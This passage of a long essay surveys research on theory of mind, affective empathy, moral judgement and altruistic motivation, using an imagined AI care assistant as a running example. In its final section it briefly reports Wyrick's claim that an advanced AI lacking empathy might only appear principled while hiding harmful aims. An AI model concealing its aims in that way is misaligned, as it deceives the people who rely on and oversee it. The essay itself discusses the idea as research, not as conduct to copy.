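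Affective empathy does not seem to be one thing in the brain either. According to *Dissociating Empathy From Perspective-Taking* (2019), no single network is active whenever people empathize. Sharing pain or other negative feelings activates the anterior insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, and the anterior midcingulate cortex, near the midline, while sharing joy activates other regions. *Ideological values are parametrically associated with empathy neural response to vicarious suffering* describes research in which even two kinds of suffering activated different networks. One network responded to physical injuries and the other to emotional losses, such as a death in the family. Thinking about the other person's mind played a larger part in the response to emotional losses. So the old man's hip and his fear of hospital might affect a visitor through somewhat different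 brain networks.

Some critics think the division into two systems is partly a product of the experiments. Zaki (2011) argues that researchers exaggerated the separation because they relied on tasks designed to isolate each system, and that newer studies show the systems are active together and influence each other. Levy and Bader (2020), in *Graded Empathy*, add that finding two components is unsurprising because researchers built their questionnaires and pictures to capture two.

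Levy and Bader would rather describe empathy as a matter of degree. They cite research by Grice-Jackson and colleagues, who showed people others in pain. Some participants noticed no pain of their own, some felt upset, and some felt pain in a particular part of the body. This is good evidence that people feel with others to different degrees. It doesn't show whether the people who felt pain were better at working out what the sufferer believed, so theory of mind could still be a separate capacity. Zaki's objection is more serious, but an experiment that isolates two systems can succeed only if they are at least partly separable.

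### Training one capacity at a time

If people can improve at one capacity without improving at another, that is evidence that the two are at least partly separate. The best-known attempt to test this is the ReSource project in Germany, in which volunteers trained for three months at a time. One programme, Presence, taught attention to the body and the present moment. Another, Affect, taught compassion and how to handle difficult emotions. The third, Perspective, taught people to observe their own thoughts and take other people's points of view.

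Trautwein and colleagues (2020) tested participants with the EmpaToM task between programmes. Compassion increased most after the Affect programme, and theory-of-mind performance improved only after the Perspective programme. In brain scans from the same project, Valk and colleagues (2017) found that cortical thickness changed in different regions depending on the programme.

The improvement in theory of mind is the more convincing result. People who have just practised compassion for three months know what the researchers hope to see, and may rate their compassion higher for that reason. It is harder to please a researcher by getting more theory of mind questions right. Three months of learning to care about others also apparently did not make people better at working out what others think.

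However, these results separate theory of mind from compassion, not from affective empathy. The Affect programme was not designed to make people share more of others' pain, and someone can become more compassionate while sharing less of it.

Attempts to increase empathy through training or other interventions generally have modest effects. In a review, Niazi reports an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations for mindfulness programmes longer than 24 hours and about 0.2 for magnetic stimulation of the brain. He thinks training and stimulation change cognitive empathy more reliably than affective empathy, which would also suggest that the two are partly independent. But many of the studies he reviews rely on questionnaires or short laboratory tasks, so it isn't clear how much people's everyday behaviour changes.

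### Psychopathy and autism

Clinical groups appear to show the clearest double dissociation. People with psychopathy are said to understand others well but feel little for them, and autistic people to feel for others but have trouble understanding them. Jones and colleagues (2010) found roughly this contrast in boys. Those with psychopathic tendencies reported caring less about people they might hurt but could work out what others were thinking, while autistic boys showed the opposite pattern. The claim still appears in reviews, including those by Niazi and by Saladino and colleagues.

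People with psychopathy do not have an intact theory of mind in every respect. *Autistic traits and positive psychotic experiences modulate the association of psychopathic tendencies* (Gillespie, Mitchell and Abu-Akel, 2017) reviews studies in which they had difficulty judging feelings from facial expressions and simulated conversations, but not from pictures of eyes. Their ability to infer thoughts and beliefs seemed largely unaffected, so, as with ventromedial damage, the difficulty was mostly in judging feelings.

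People with more psychopathic traits may also be somewhat worse at inferring beliefs. Gillespie and colleagues had 55 healthy adults watch a short film and answer questions about what the characters were thinking and feeling. Those with more psychopathic traits made more mistakes about feelings. They also made more mistakes about thoughts and intentions, unless they had few autistic traits or relatively many psychosis-like experiences. This counts against the idea that psychopathic traits leave theory of mind intact. But with only 55 participants, I would not put much weight on how these traits combine, and the result may not apply to people with a diagnosis.

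A further qualification is that people with psychopathy may be able to feel empathy but seldom do. Scheffer and colleagues describe experiments in which psychopathic offenders showed little empathy spontaneously but did show it when researchers encouraged them to. A person who needs help is little better off with an assistant that can empathize only when reminded than with one that cannot empathize at all.

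Not all children who behave badly towards others lack feeling for them. *Affect Recognition, Theory of Mind, and Empathy in Preschool Children* (2023) compares about 50 preschoolers with and without behaviour problems such as aggression. The groups did not differ in how readily they caught others' emotions, but they differed in attention to others' feelings and in understanding others' beliefs. The children with behaviour problems did not have psychopathy, and most presumably never will, but their difficulty looks more like the one the standard account assigns to autism.

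For autism, the most important correction concerns alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions. It is common in autistic people, but many do not have it, and many people who have it are not autistic. In 2013, Bird and Cook proposed that alexithymia, not autism itself, explains some autistic people's emotional difficulties. This would help explain why studies of affective empathy in autism disagree, since the results would depend on how many participants had alexithymia. Gillespie and colleagues note a similar argument about theory of mind, that autistic people's trouble inferring feelings may also come from alexithymia.

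Brain imaging partly fits this proposal. Saladino and colleagues cite evidence that people with alexithymia have less activity in the anterior insula both when they try to understand their own emotions and when they empathize with someone else's pain. People who cannot tell whether they are sad or tired would plausibly find it harder to share someone else's sadness.

If Bird and Cook are right, comparing an autistic group with a psychopathic group is a poor way to find out how affective empathy and theory of mind are related, because each group is mixed and its average may describe few of its members. Alexithymia also suggests a connection that the standard account leaves out, since the ability to identify one's own feelings may contribute both to sharing other people's feelings and to inferring what those feelings are.

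In the imaging study *No Words for Feelings?* (2020), people with alexithymia had more activity than other participants in the left inferior frontal gyrus when they named other people's emotions, but not when they reported how aroused they felt themselves. The researchers suggest that the people with alexithymia were compensating cognitively for a weaker emotional response. The left inferior frontal gyrus is also important for language, which may be why the naming task engaged it. It is part of the area that the 2009 lesion study linked to emotional empathy, so it is probably a mistake to treat that area as the place where people feel with others.

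### Which kind of module the evidence supports

The case for separate systems is strongest for inferring what people believe and being moved by what happens to them. The two activate different brain regions, training can improve the first without obviously improving the second, and some psychopathic people seem good at the first but poor at the second. The case is much weaker for inferring feelings and sharing them. Ventromedial prefrontal damage and alexithymia seem to affect both, and few studies have measured sharing separately from concern and distress.

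None of this amounts to a module in Fodor's sense, because what people infer about someone changes what they feel for them. *The interplay of neural networks enabling social interaction*, which presents a new version of the EmpaToM task, gives an example. A man and his partner have long wanted a child. She tells him that she is pregnant, but all he can think about is that he has just lost his job. A listener who doesn't realize that he is worried about supporting a family will take this as good news and won't share his distress. An affective empathy system without access to theory of mind would often share the wrong feeling. The researchers designed some of their stories so that empathy makes theory of mind easier or harder, which should show how strongly empathy affects theory of mind.

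The looser sense of "module", which requires only specialization for a function, fits better, though theory of mind and affective empathy each seem to consist of several specialized processes and to share some of them. Simon's near decomposability may be the best description. How bad people feel during a 15-second video is a poor predictor of whether they will answer the next question correctly, but over years, someone who cannot identify her own fear may become worse at both recognizing other people's fear and feeling it with them.

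## Whether moral judgement is a capacity of its own

Someone can be good at inferring what other people believe without being much moved by what happens to them. It is less clear whether working out what is right is a third capacity. When the old man's assistant considers having him carried out to the ambulance against his will, she may use a system that deals only with right and wrong, or she may just combine what she has inferred about him with what she feels for him. Researchers mostly study this through moral judgement, which means deciding whether an act is permissible, either instantly or after long thought.

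### Four accounts of moral judgement

Much of the debate is about two imaginary cases. In both, a runaway train is about to kill five people. In the switch case, you can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, you can stop it only by pushing a stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people would divert the train but would not push the stranger, although either action would save five people and kill one.

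The legal scholar John Mikhail and the psychologist Marc Hauser attribute such judgements to a dedicated moral faculty, which they model on grammar. English speakers hear at once that "the dog big barked" is wrong, even if they cannot state the rule it breaks. Similarly, Mikhail thinks people automatically analyse an act into its causes, intentions and effects, then apply rules to that analysis. Under one of these rules, harm is worse as a means to an end than as a side effect. Pushing the stranger uses his body to stop the train, but the death on the other track is a side effect, since turning the switch would save the five even if that track were empty.

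In 2006, Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Hauser asked people to justify judgements of this kind. Many had followed the rule about means and side effects but could not state it, as one would expect if they were using something like a grammar. But people also cannot explain how they recognize faces, so their inability to state the rule does not show that it belongs to a system specific to morality.

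*tDCS Over DLPFC Leads to Less Utilitarian Response in Moral-Personal Judgment* summarizes the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, in which an automatic emotional response conflicts with a controlled, "utilitarian" calculation of which choice has the best consequences overall. According to the theory, the thought of pushing a man to his death produces an emotional response too strong for the calculation to overcome. The thought of turning a switch does not, so most people follow the calculation.

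On a third account, people put moral judgements together from abilities they also use for other things. Young and James Dungan defended this view in their 2012 article *Where in the brain is morality? Everywhere and maybe nowhere*. Cushman (2015), in *Deconstructing intent to reconstruct morality*, calls representations of mental states a crucial input to moral judgement. He analyses an intentional act as a causal chain from a person's beliefs and desires to their action and its results. People could use the same analysis for non-moral purposes, such as predicting what a colleague will do next.

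According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help*, Julia Haas, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, argues that people usually credit the mind with reasoning and feeling but overlook a third function, assigning value. This function influences even where people look. People can value abstract things such as equality as well as concrete ones such as food, so Haas suggests that the same process may support morality. If so, reinforcement learning, which already trains machines to act on estimates of value, might extend to moral questions.

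These accounts are partly compatible. Greene's two processes could both be general-purpose, and either could work by assigning values. The moral faculty is the boldest proposal because it requires a mechanism that works only on moral questions. Even so, it would need theory of mind to infer what someone intended.

### Judging what someone meant to do

A woman stirs a powder into her friend's coffee, believing it is poison. The powder is sugar, and the friend enjoys the coffee. Nobody can see what she did wrong without considering what she believed.

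Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010), in *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial stimulation*, used magnetic pulses to disrupt the right temporoparietal junction, one of the regions active during theory of mind. According to Live Science's *Morality Altered by Brain Stimulation*, eight people in one experiment received the pulses before reading a set of stories, and twelve others in a second experiment received them at the moment of judgement. Both groups rated the characters' actions from 1 (absolutely forbidden) to 7 (absolutely permissible). In both experiments, people judged failed attempts at harm as more permissible after this stimulation than after stimulation of a control site. Young told Live Science that they also judged accidents more harshly. Rebecca Saxe, who led the research, told MIT News that the pulses biased people's judgements but did not reverse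 them.

The result shows that moral judgement uses theory of mind, but not that the region makes moral judgements. A commenter in an online discussion of the study, *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction*, compares the disruption to a stroke that leaves a patient unaware of one side of the visual field. The patient would stop condemning wrongs committed on that side, but his morality would not change. The researchers had already proposed that the pulses affect "an input to moral judgment" and not the process of judging.

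With samples this small, the result needs replication, and other researchers have only partly replicated it. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction*, randomly assigned people to three treatments using a weak electric current. According to the review *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, people blamed failed attempts less when the current was set to dampen the right junction and excite the left, which fits the 2010 result. But Massaro, Durieux and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the role of belief information in moral judgments*, excited the right junction and found that people blamed accidents less, with no change for failed attempts. Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues (2016), in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, suggest that the region contributes to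 moral judgement in more than one way, and that different methods of stimulation bring out different contributions. The region seems to affect how much people consider intentions, but nobody can yet predict which judgements stimulation will change.

Being able to infer a belief does not guarantee that a person will use it in moral judgement. Joseph Moran and colleagues (2011) gave autistic adults a standard test of understanding false beliefs, and they did as well as other people. The autistic adults then judged stories in which someone caused harm by accident or tried to cause harm and failed. Other people judged the accidents less wrong than the failed attempts, but the autistic group did not reliably do so. They seemed to give too little weight to the lack of harmful intent in the accidents. Their judgements of failed attempts, deliberate harms and harmless acts were much like everyone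 else's. An AI could have the same problem if its theory of mind module passes every test but the module that judges acts gives too little weight to its output.

How much weight an intention deserves also depends on what was done. Young and Saxe (2011) compared harmful acts with violations of purity, such as incest and eating taboo substances. Participants judged people who had accidentally harmed someone less harshly than people who had accidentally committed incest. In both cases, theory of mind can supply the information that the person did not know what they were doing, but something else must determine how much that should excuse them.

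### Judging acts that feel terrible

The best-known evidence that feelings influence moral judgement comes from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) studied six such patients, along with twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people. The six had normal intelligence, but relatives' reports and interviews showed that they had lost much of their capacity for empathy, guilt and embarrassment.

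Everyone read 50 scenarios and said whether they would carry out a proposed action. Eighteen scenarios had nothing to do with morality, 11 involved "impersonal" moral choices, such as turning the switch, and 21 involved "personal" ones, such as pushing the stranger. The ventromedial patients differed from the others only on the 13 personal scenarios that had divided the other participants. In one of these, the choice was whether to smother their own baby to save other people. The patients' odds of saying yes to these 13 were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the group with other brain damage. In the remaining eight personal scenarios, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of looking after it, every ventromedial patient said no.

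Koenigs and his colleagues designed the study partly to test the claim, which they attribute to Hauser and Mikhail, that emotion follows moral judgement and does not help to produce it. If that were right, people with blunted emotions should have judged all the scenarios normally. They did not, which is a serious problem for the claim. There could still be a separate moral faculty, though, if emotion affects judgement only when the faculty's rules conflict.

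But the patients also judged more normally than one might expect if moral judgement depended mainly on feeling. Healthy people had rated the 8 easy scenarios about as emotional as the 13 hard ones, yet the patients still gave the usual answers to the easy ones. Koenigs and his colleagues think the patients relied on explicit rules they still knew, one against harming people and one for saving as many as possible. These rules agree about the abandoned baby but conflict about the smothered one, so feeling may matter most when a person knows two good rules and cannot follow both.

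A person who gives the "utilitarian" answer and agrees to push the stranger may do so because she cares about the five lives, or because pushing a man to his death does not bother her much. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* supports the second explanation for some people. It links reduced concern for others to more utilitarian answers in people with alexithymia, and lists other groups with the same pattern, including people with frontotemporal dementia. Bodily reactions also fit this explanation. According to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, healthy people who sweat less in response to these dilemmas are more willing to endorse the harm, and ventromedial patients show no sweat response before they endorse it.

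But blunted emotion does not explain everything about these patients. *The role of social cognition in decision making* reports that ventromedial patients were more likely than other people to refuse unfair offers in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Refusing cost them money and looks like the result of too much emotion. Koenigs and his colleagues answer that the damage weakens feelings for others but also makes anger harder to control. That is plausible, but it means that "emotion" covers at least two things here.

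The damage may also affect what the patients understand. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of lesion studies, describes patients who ignored intentions and judged acts mostly by their outcomes. They even judged attempted murder more leniently than other people did. Young and her colleagues saw a similar effect when they disrupted a different region, the right temporoparietal junction. The patients may have failed to infer the intention, or they may have inferred it but felt nothing about a murder that did not happen.

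*Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found that patients with damage to the hippocampus were less likely than healthy people to approve of sacrificing one person to save several. They were also more emotionally aroused during the task. Because the hippocampus is known for its role in memory rather than morality, this is some support for the view that people make moral judgements with general abilities.

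Greene associates the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with deliberate control, so his theory also predicts that disrupting it should weaken the calculation of consequences and let emotion dominate. Jeurissen, Sack and colleagues (2014), in *TMS affects moral judgment, showing the role of DLPFC and TPJ*, disrupted the region on the right side with magnetic pulses, and people became less willing to sacrifice one person in personal dilemmas. But when other researchers disrupted the same region before people made their judgements, utilitarian answers became more common. They concluded that the region also helps to integrate emotion into the decision. People clearly weigh emotional reactions against consequences, but it seems doubtful that each region handles only one of these processes.

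### Looking for a moral region

A dedicated moral faculty might have its own brain circuitry. Bzdok and colleagues (2012) combined 247 comparisons from brain imaging studies, with 1,790 participants in total, to look for what moral judgement shares with theory of mind and empathy. The comparisons covered moral judgement (67), theory of mind (68) and empathy (112).

Every region that was consistently active during moral judgement also appeared in the results for theory of mind or for empathy. The overlap with theory of mind was much larger, and included the temporoparietal junction on both sides and much of the medial prefrontal cortex. Only one area, in the upper part of the medial prefrontal cortex, was shared with empathy alone. The anterior insula and midcingulate cortex, the regions most closely associated with sharing feelings, did not appear in the moral results. The researchers concluded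 that moral judgement draws on widely distributed, general-purpose networks and that affective sharing is unlikely to be part of it.

The second conclusion is less secure than the first. Most of the moral tasks and many of the theory-of-mind tasks used written stories, while the empathy tasks mostly used pictures. The researchers also excluded studies of empathy for pain. They warn that artificial stories may exaggerate the role of thinking over feeling.

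The brain regions involved in moral judgement also depend on the type of question. *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 articles on dilemmas with 28 on simpler judgements, such as whether it is wrong to kill someone for money. Both activated the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction. Dilemmas engaged the temporoparietal junction more, and the simpler judgements engaged regions associated with valuing things, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The statistical threshold for these differences was lenient, so the shared regions are the safer finding. Even so, a theory based mainly on dilemmas about runaway trains could easily overstate how much people reason about ordinary cases of cruelty.

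These results are evidence against a large brain region reserved for morality, but they do not rule out a moral faculty that uses small circuits within shared regions. The shared regions may also do different work each time, just as one processor can run both a calculator and a spreadsheet program.

### Whether psychopathic people know right from wrong

If moral judgement depended on being moved by other people's distress, people with psychopathy should be bad at it. In 1995, the psychologist James Blair suggested a mechanism that would explain why. He proposed that humans have a violence inhibition mechanism, similar to the one that makes some animals stop attacking when an opponent shows submission. On his account, seeing someone frightened or in tears makes a child stop and feel bad. After enough of these experiences, the child finds the thought of hitting someone unpleasant even when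 nobody is crying, and comes to regard hitting as wrong because it hurts the victim, whatever the rules say. A child without the mechanism could still learn that hitting is against the rules, but would see it as the same kind of offence as talking in class.

The moral/conventional task tests for this difference. Participants hear about acts that hurt someone, such as one child hitting another, and acts that only break a convention, such as talking in class. They say whether each act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Even young children usually say that hitting would still be wrong but talking would be fine.

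Blair gave the task to ten psychopathic men and ten other men in secure hospitals. The psychopathic group did not make the distinction, and they mentioned the victim's welfare less often when explaining why an act was wrong. But they said that talking in class would be wrong even with permission, whereas his theory most naturally predicts that they would say hitting was fine with permission. Blair suggested that they hoped to be released and were trying to show how well they had learned society's rules. If so, their answers may be weak evidence of what they understood.

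Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) removed the incentive to look good by calling every act deeply wrong. They told 109 prisoners in advance how many acts on a list were moral violations and asked them to pick those out. Prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, although some components of the score did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

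In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Hauser reached a stronger conclusion using dilemmas like the footbridge case. Psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people all judged personal harms less permissible than impersonal ones, and the psychopathic group's pattern of answers matched the others'. Psychopaths may well know right from wrong without caring about it, but a questionnaire about hypothetical dilemmas tests only whether they know it.

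A meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018) found that people with more psychopathic traits tended to give unusual moral judgements, but the relationship was small. People with these traits may also reach ordinary judgements in an unusual way. Lenzen, Donges and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths*, combined imaging studies and found atypical activity in several regions, including the amygdala and the inferior parietal cortex, though they call their findings preliminary. A psychopathic man could know that hitting is wrong in roughly the way that most people know a fact of geography, and a test that records only his answers would not detect the difference.

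Autistic children provide a different test of Blair's mechanism. Alan Leslie, Ron Mallon and Jennifer DiCorcia (2006) found that autistic children who had serious difficulty with theory of mind still judged it bad to hurt another child. The researchers also told them about a child who eats her own biscuit, which makes another child, a "cry baby", burst into tears. Neither the autistic children nor typically developing preschoolers condemned the child who ate the biscuit. If they judged any act that makes someone cry to be wrong, they would have condemned her, so they must have taken into account whose biscuit it was.

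Together with Moran's results, this suggests that severe difficulties with theory of mind leave some moral judgements intact and impair others. A child can know that hitting is bad without knowing much about what the hitter was thinking. Deciding how much to blame someone for an accident is harder, because it depends on what that person knew.

### What a moral component would need from the others

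None of the groups described here lost moral judgement while keeping both theory of mind and normal emotion. A patient like that would be the best evidence for a dedicated moral faculty. Every group with unusual moral judgements also has difficulty using beliefs, feeling for others or, after hippocampal damage, with memory. For now, the evidence fits better with the view that people assemble moral judgements from general abilities than with a dedicated faculty. Greene's theory plausibly explains what happens when those abilities lead to different answers.

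Moral judgement can still be a distinct function. Someone can know that a man caused an accident innocently, and feel sorry for his victim, without knowing how much to blame him. They must also decide how much his innocence counts, and people decide this differently for harm and for incest. The children who excused the biscuit-eater also needed an idea of ownership, which they could not get from theory of mind or from sympathy for the cry baby.

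Haas's account may help explain how people combine such different considerations, since assigning values would let them compare a promise with a broken hip. It also fits one interpretation of what the ventromedial cortex does. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, describe a proposal by Amitai Shenhav and Greene that the region integrates different considerations into an overall judgement, but note that its precise function is unsettled. However, if assigning value influences even where people look, it is involved in almost everything they do, so it doesn't explain what makes some judgements moral. Nor does it explain which values are right, since a care assistant trained to value hearing "I'm fine" also assigns values.

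A builder could therefore give a machine a separate component for moral reasoning, with its own weights and training, but that component would still depend on information from the others. If the component that infers mental states infers that the old man is comfortable and wants to be left alone, even excellent moral reasoning will probably lead to the conclusion that the assistant should leave. The moral component also needs information about his fear of hospital, but the system that supplies it need not share the fear. The psychopathic offenders' ordinary answers suggest that a system can reach many correct verdicts without much feeling, at least when someone has already described the situation.

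Most experiments on moral judgement use stories that state the relevant facts, such as that a woman believed a powder was poison. But if a man sitting in his living room tells an AI assistant that nothing hurts when he is in pain, the assistant has to notice the pain before it can begin moral reasoning. A moral component that scores well on written stories might therefore do much worse in a situation like this.

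## Which capacities altruistic motivation requires

People who want to build altruistic AI often assume that it would have to understand others and also empathize with them. The reasoning usually goes something like this:

1. To help someone for their own sake, a helper must know what they need.
2. Knowing is not enough, because the need must also motivate the helper to act.
3. Only empathy can make another person's need motivate a helper in this way.
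4. So altruism requires both theory of mind and empathy.

Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, accepts something close to the third premise. Wyrick thinks AI needs affective empathy for its ethics to be more than superficial imitation, and that without it an advanced system might only appear principled while hiding harmful aims.

The argument works only if each capacity is necessary for altruistic motivation, which is a much stronger claim than that each one helps. Good eyesight helps a nurse notice that a patient has turned pale, but blind people can care about the sick. Good eyesight isn't sufficient for caring either, since plenty of people notice and do nothing. A capacity might also be necessary for helping someone but not for wanting them to do well.

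### How much a helper has to understand

In *Mindreading and the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Altruistic Motivation*, Shaun Nichols (2001) asked how far altruism depends on understanding other minds. A longer draft, *Mindreading and the Core Architecture of Moral Psychology*, first considers the possibility that altruism requires no such understanding. On this view, other people's distress is unpleasant to be near, and helping them is one way to make it stop. Nichols compares the distress to bad music from a stereo, which a listener can try to stop by turning the knobs without knowing any electronics, or escape by leaving the room if that fails.

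People often help when they could easily leave. In an experiment by Clark and Word, participants walked past a room where a man cried out and pretended that an electric shock had knocked him unconscious. All of them offered help if he was no longer touching the equipment, and more than 90 per cent did so even if he was still touching it and they might have been shocked themselves.

Nichols infers that the motive to help must come from something that lasts after the helper has walked away from the person in distress. The obvious candidate is the belief that the person is in distress, because leaving ends the sight and sound of the person but not the belief. Nichols therefore proposes a "Concern Mechanism", which responds to this belief by producing a feeling that motivates helping. The only theory of mind it needs is the ability to attribute distress to someone else. The helper doesn't have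 to imagine being that person, or even understand that other people can have beliefs different from their own.

His main evidence is that toddlers comfort people. One 15-month-old boy brought a crying friend his own teddy bear and security blanket. He apparently wanted to comfort his friend but assumed that what comforted him would comfort anyone. In a study by Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and colleagues, mothers recorded how their children reacted when someone was upset. The children showed concern on 9 per cent of the occasions that arose naturally at 13 to 15 months, and on 25 per cent at 23 to 25 months. Yet children usually fail standard tests of false belief until they are about four.

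Nichols distinguishes two ways of being egocentric: helping others only when you think it will benefit you, and assuming that others want and feel what you would. A successful fraudster is egocentric only in the first way. The boy with the teddy bear may be egocentric only in the second, so his gift can be altruistic even if it is useless.

Toddlers may understand more than Nichols supposed. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon found that 15-month-olds looked longer when an adult searched for a toy where it really was than when she searched where she had last seen it, as if they expected her to act on a false belief. Later attempts to replicate such findings have had mixed results. Nichols notes that children who comfort others can probably already recognize desires they do not share. If so, their comforting is not evidence that altruism is possible without that ability. But he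 sees no reason why the ability should be essential, and it is hard to think of one, since a boy who assumes that everyone likes teddy bears can still want his friend to stop hurting.

It is less certain that toddlers help for the other person's sake. Roessler and Perner's *Pro-social cognition* (2015) describes children in their second year as routinely and almost reliably helping, informing and comforting others. This suggests more dependable helping than the mothers' records do, perhaps because picking up something an adult has dropped is easier than knowing how to respond to tears. In a discussion published by the National Humanities Center (2009), Batson told the psychologist Felix Warneken that much of this helping probably does not come from empathic concern. It might not be altruistic, or the altruism might have another source.

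Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Michael Tomasello (2012) found some evidence that young children's helping is altruistic. They measured two-year-olds' pupils, which widen with arousal, while the children watched an adult who could not reach an object. The pupils shrank about as much when another adult handed over the object as when the child did, and stayed wider when nobody helped. A child who wanted praise for helping should have been less satisfied when someone else helped instead. However, the children may just have wanted to see an interrupted task finished.

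Nichols's requirement is also a little too strict for cases he did not set out to explain. The doctor can care about the unconscious accident victim without supposing that he is in distress. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson make a similar point about Wendy, who doesn't know that her husband is deceiving her. Her friend Walter can feel sorry for her even though she is content. Sober and Wilson conclude that sympathy requires being moved by other people's situations but doesn't require beliefs about their minds.

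Nichols replies that Walter may be imagining how Wendy would feel if she found out. He also asks us to imagine aliens who don't believe that humans have minds but feel bad when they hear us moan. They might stop the moaning by treating our injuries, but it would be odd to call this altruism. The doctor differs from the aliens because she thinks of the unconscious man as someone for whom things can go well or badly. A helper seems to need at least this understanding, which usually includes recognizing distress but doesn't require the other person to be feeling anything at the time.

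A richer theory of mind may still make people more helpful. Imuta, Henry and colleagues, in *Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood*, combined 76 studies of 6,432 children aged 2 to 12. Children with better theory of mind tended to do more to benefit others, but the correlation was only 0.19, so differences in one account for less than 4 per cent of the differences in the other. This is about what one would expect if children need only a basic grasp of other people's condition to want to help, and a better grasp is sometimes useful. It doesn't prove that the basic grasp is necessary, since nearly all of these children presumably had it.

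Prosocial behaviour is also a mixed category. *A construct divided* separates helping, sharing and comforting, which make different demands on children's social understanding and develop along different paths. A child who hands over a dropped pencil only has to see what someone is trying to do, but working out why a friend is crying may be much harder. In a more recent meta-analysis, *Theory of mind, empathy, and prosocial behavior in children and adolescent*, Qiu, Gao and colleagues (2024) note that findings about theory of mind and prosocial behaviour remain inconsistent, and these differences may be part of the reason.

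### Why knowing is not enough

A fraudster can know what his victims want without wanting them to have it. Altruism therefore requires something that connects knowledge of another person's need to a motive to meet it. Philosophers disagree about whether this connection has to be a feeling.

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel argued that altruistic motivation does not require empathy. Suppose a man is standing on your gouty toes. You want him to move, and you also think he has a reason to, because he is hurting you. If your pain gives him a reason, his pain would also give you one, and rational people can act on the reasons they recognize.

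If Nagel is right, people who are indifferent to others' pain are making a mistake in reasoning. But many people, some of them clever, make that mistake. A builder who accepted Nagel's argument would still have to make sure that the assistant acted on the reasons that others' pain gives it. So the second premise seems safe as long as it doesn't specify what supplies the motive.

### Batson's escape experiments

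The best-known evidence that empathy can produce altruistic motivation comes from experiments that Batson and four colleagues published in 1981. They designed the experiments to separate empathic concern from personal distress, which people can often relieve just by leaving.

In the first experiment, 44 female students watched what they thought was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals during a memory task. Elaine was an actor on videotape who acted as though the shocks were very unpleasant. After two trials, the experimenter asked each participant whether she would take Elaine's place for the rest.

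The researchers varied how easy it was to escape. They had told half the women that they only needed to watch the first two trials, so they could refuse and leave. The others would have to watch all ten. They also varied concern by showing each woman a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with answers either like the woman's own or very different. Earlier research had found that people feel more concern for those who seem similar to them.

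| Share who offered to take Elaine's place | Easy to escape | Hard to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seems different (less concern) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seems similar (more concern) | 91% | 82% |

Women who thought Elaine was different from them mostly helped only if they would otherwise have had to keep watching her suffer, as would be expected if personal distress motivated them. Women who thought she was similar mostly helped even when they could leave, which suggests that they wanted to end her suffering, not just stop seeing it. Each group had only 11 women, but the difference was large when leaving was easy: 10 helped in the group that thought she was similar, compared with 2 in the group that thought she was different.

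A questionnaire might affect more than concern, however. As Nichols points out, people tend to like those who share their attitudes, and we tend to help people we like. A second experiment avoided this problem by giving the women a placebo that supposedly had side effects. Some expected it to make them feel warm and sensitive, so they would put any concern down to the pill and be left mainly with distress about Elaine. Others expected it to make them uneasy, so they should have put their distress down to the pill and been left mainly with concern. When escape was easy, 33 per cent of the first group helped, compared with 83 per cent of the second. When it was hard, the figures were 75 and 58 per cent.

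Later experiments often varied concern by asking people either to imagine how someone felt or to remain objective. In a 2020 meta-analysis, William McAuliffe and colleagues found that asking people to remain objective reduced their concern compared with giving no instructions, but asking them to imagine the other person's feelings did not significantly increase it. Some of these experiments may therefore show the effects of suppressing people's usual concern rather than increasing it.

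Batson also had to rule out other selfish motives for helping, such as avoiding guilt, shame or disapproval, relieving one's own sadness, or enjoying the victim's recovery. *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis (1991)* reports three tests of the last possibility. In one, only some participants expected to hear how a young woman was doing if they helped her. If people who felt empathy for her mainly wanted to share in her relief, they should have helped less when they did not expect to hear about it. The results did not fit this explanation.

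### Cialdini's reply

The psychologist Robert Cialdini had defended one of these explanations, that people help to relieve their own sadness. In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), Cialdini, Brown and colleagues proposed another. They argued that taking someone's perspective, or being close to them, makes people see part of themselves in that person, a feeling of shared identity they called "oneness". Helping would then be partly a way of looking after oneself.

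They tested the idea with 90 students. Each student imagined that a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a family member had just been evicted. The students chose how much help they would offer, from nothing or an apartment guide to more demanding options such as letting the person stay with them. They also rated how much concern, distress, sadness and oneness they felt. Across this study and two more, concern no longer predicted helping after accounting for oneness. The researchers suggested that concern is mainly an emotional signal of oneness.

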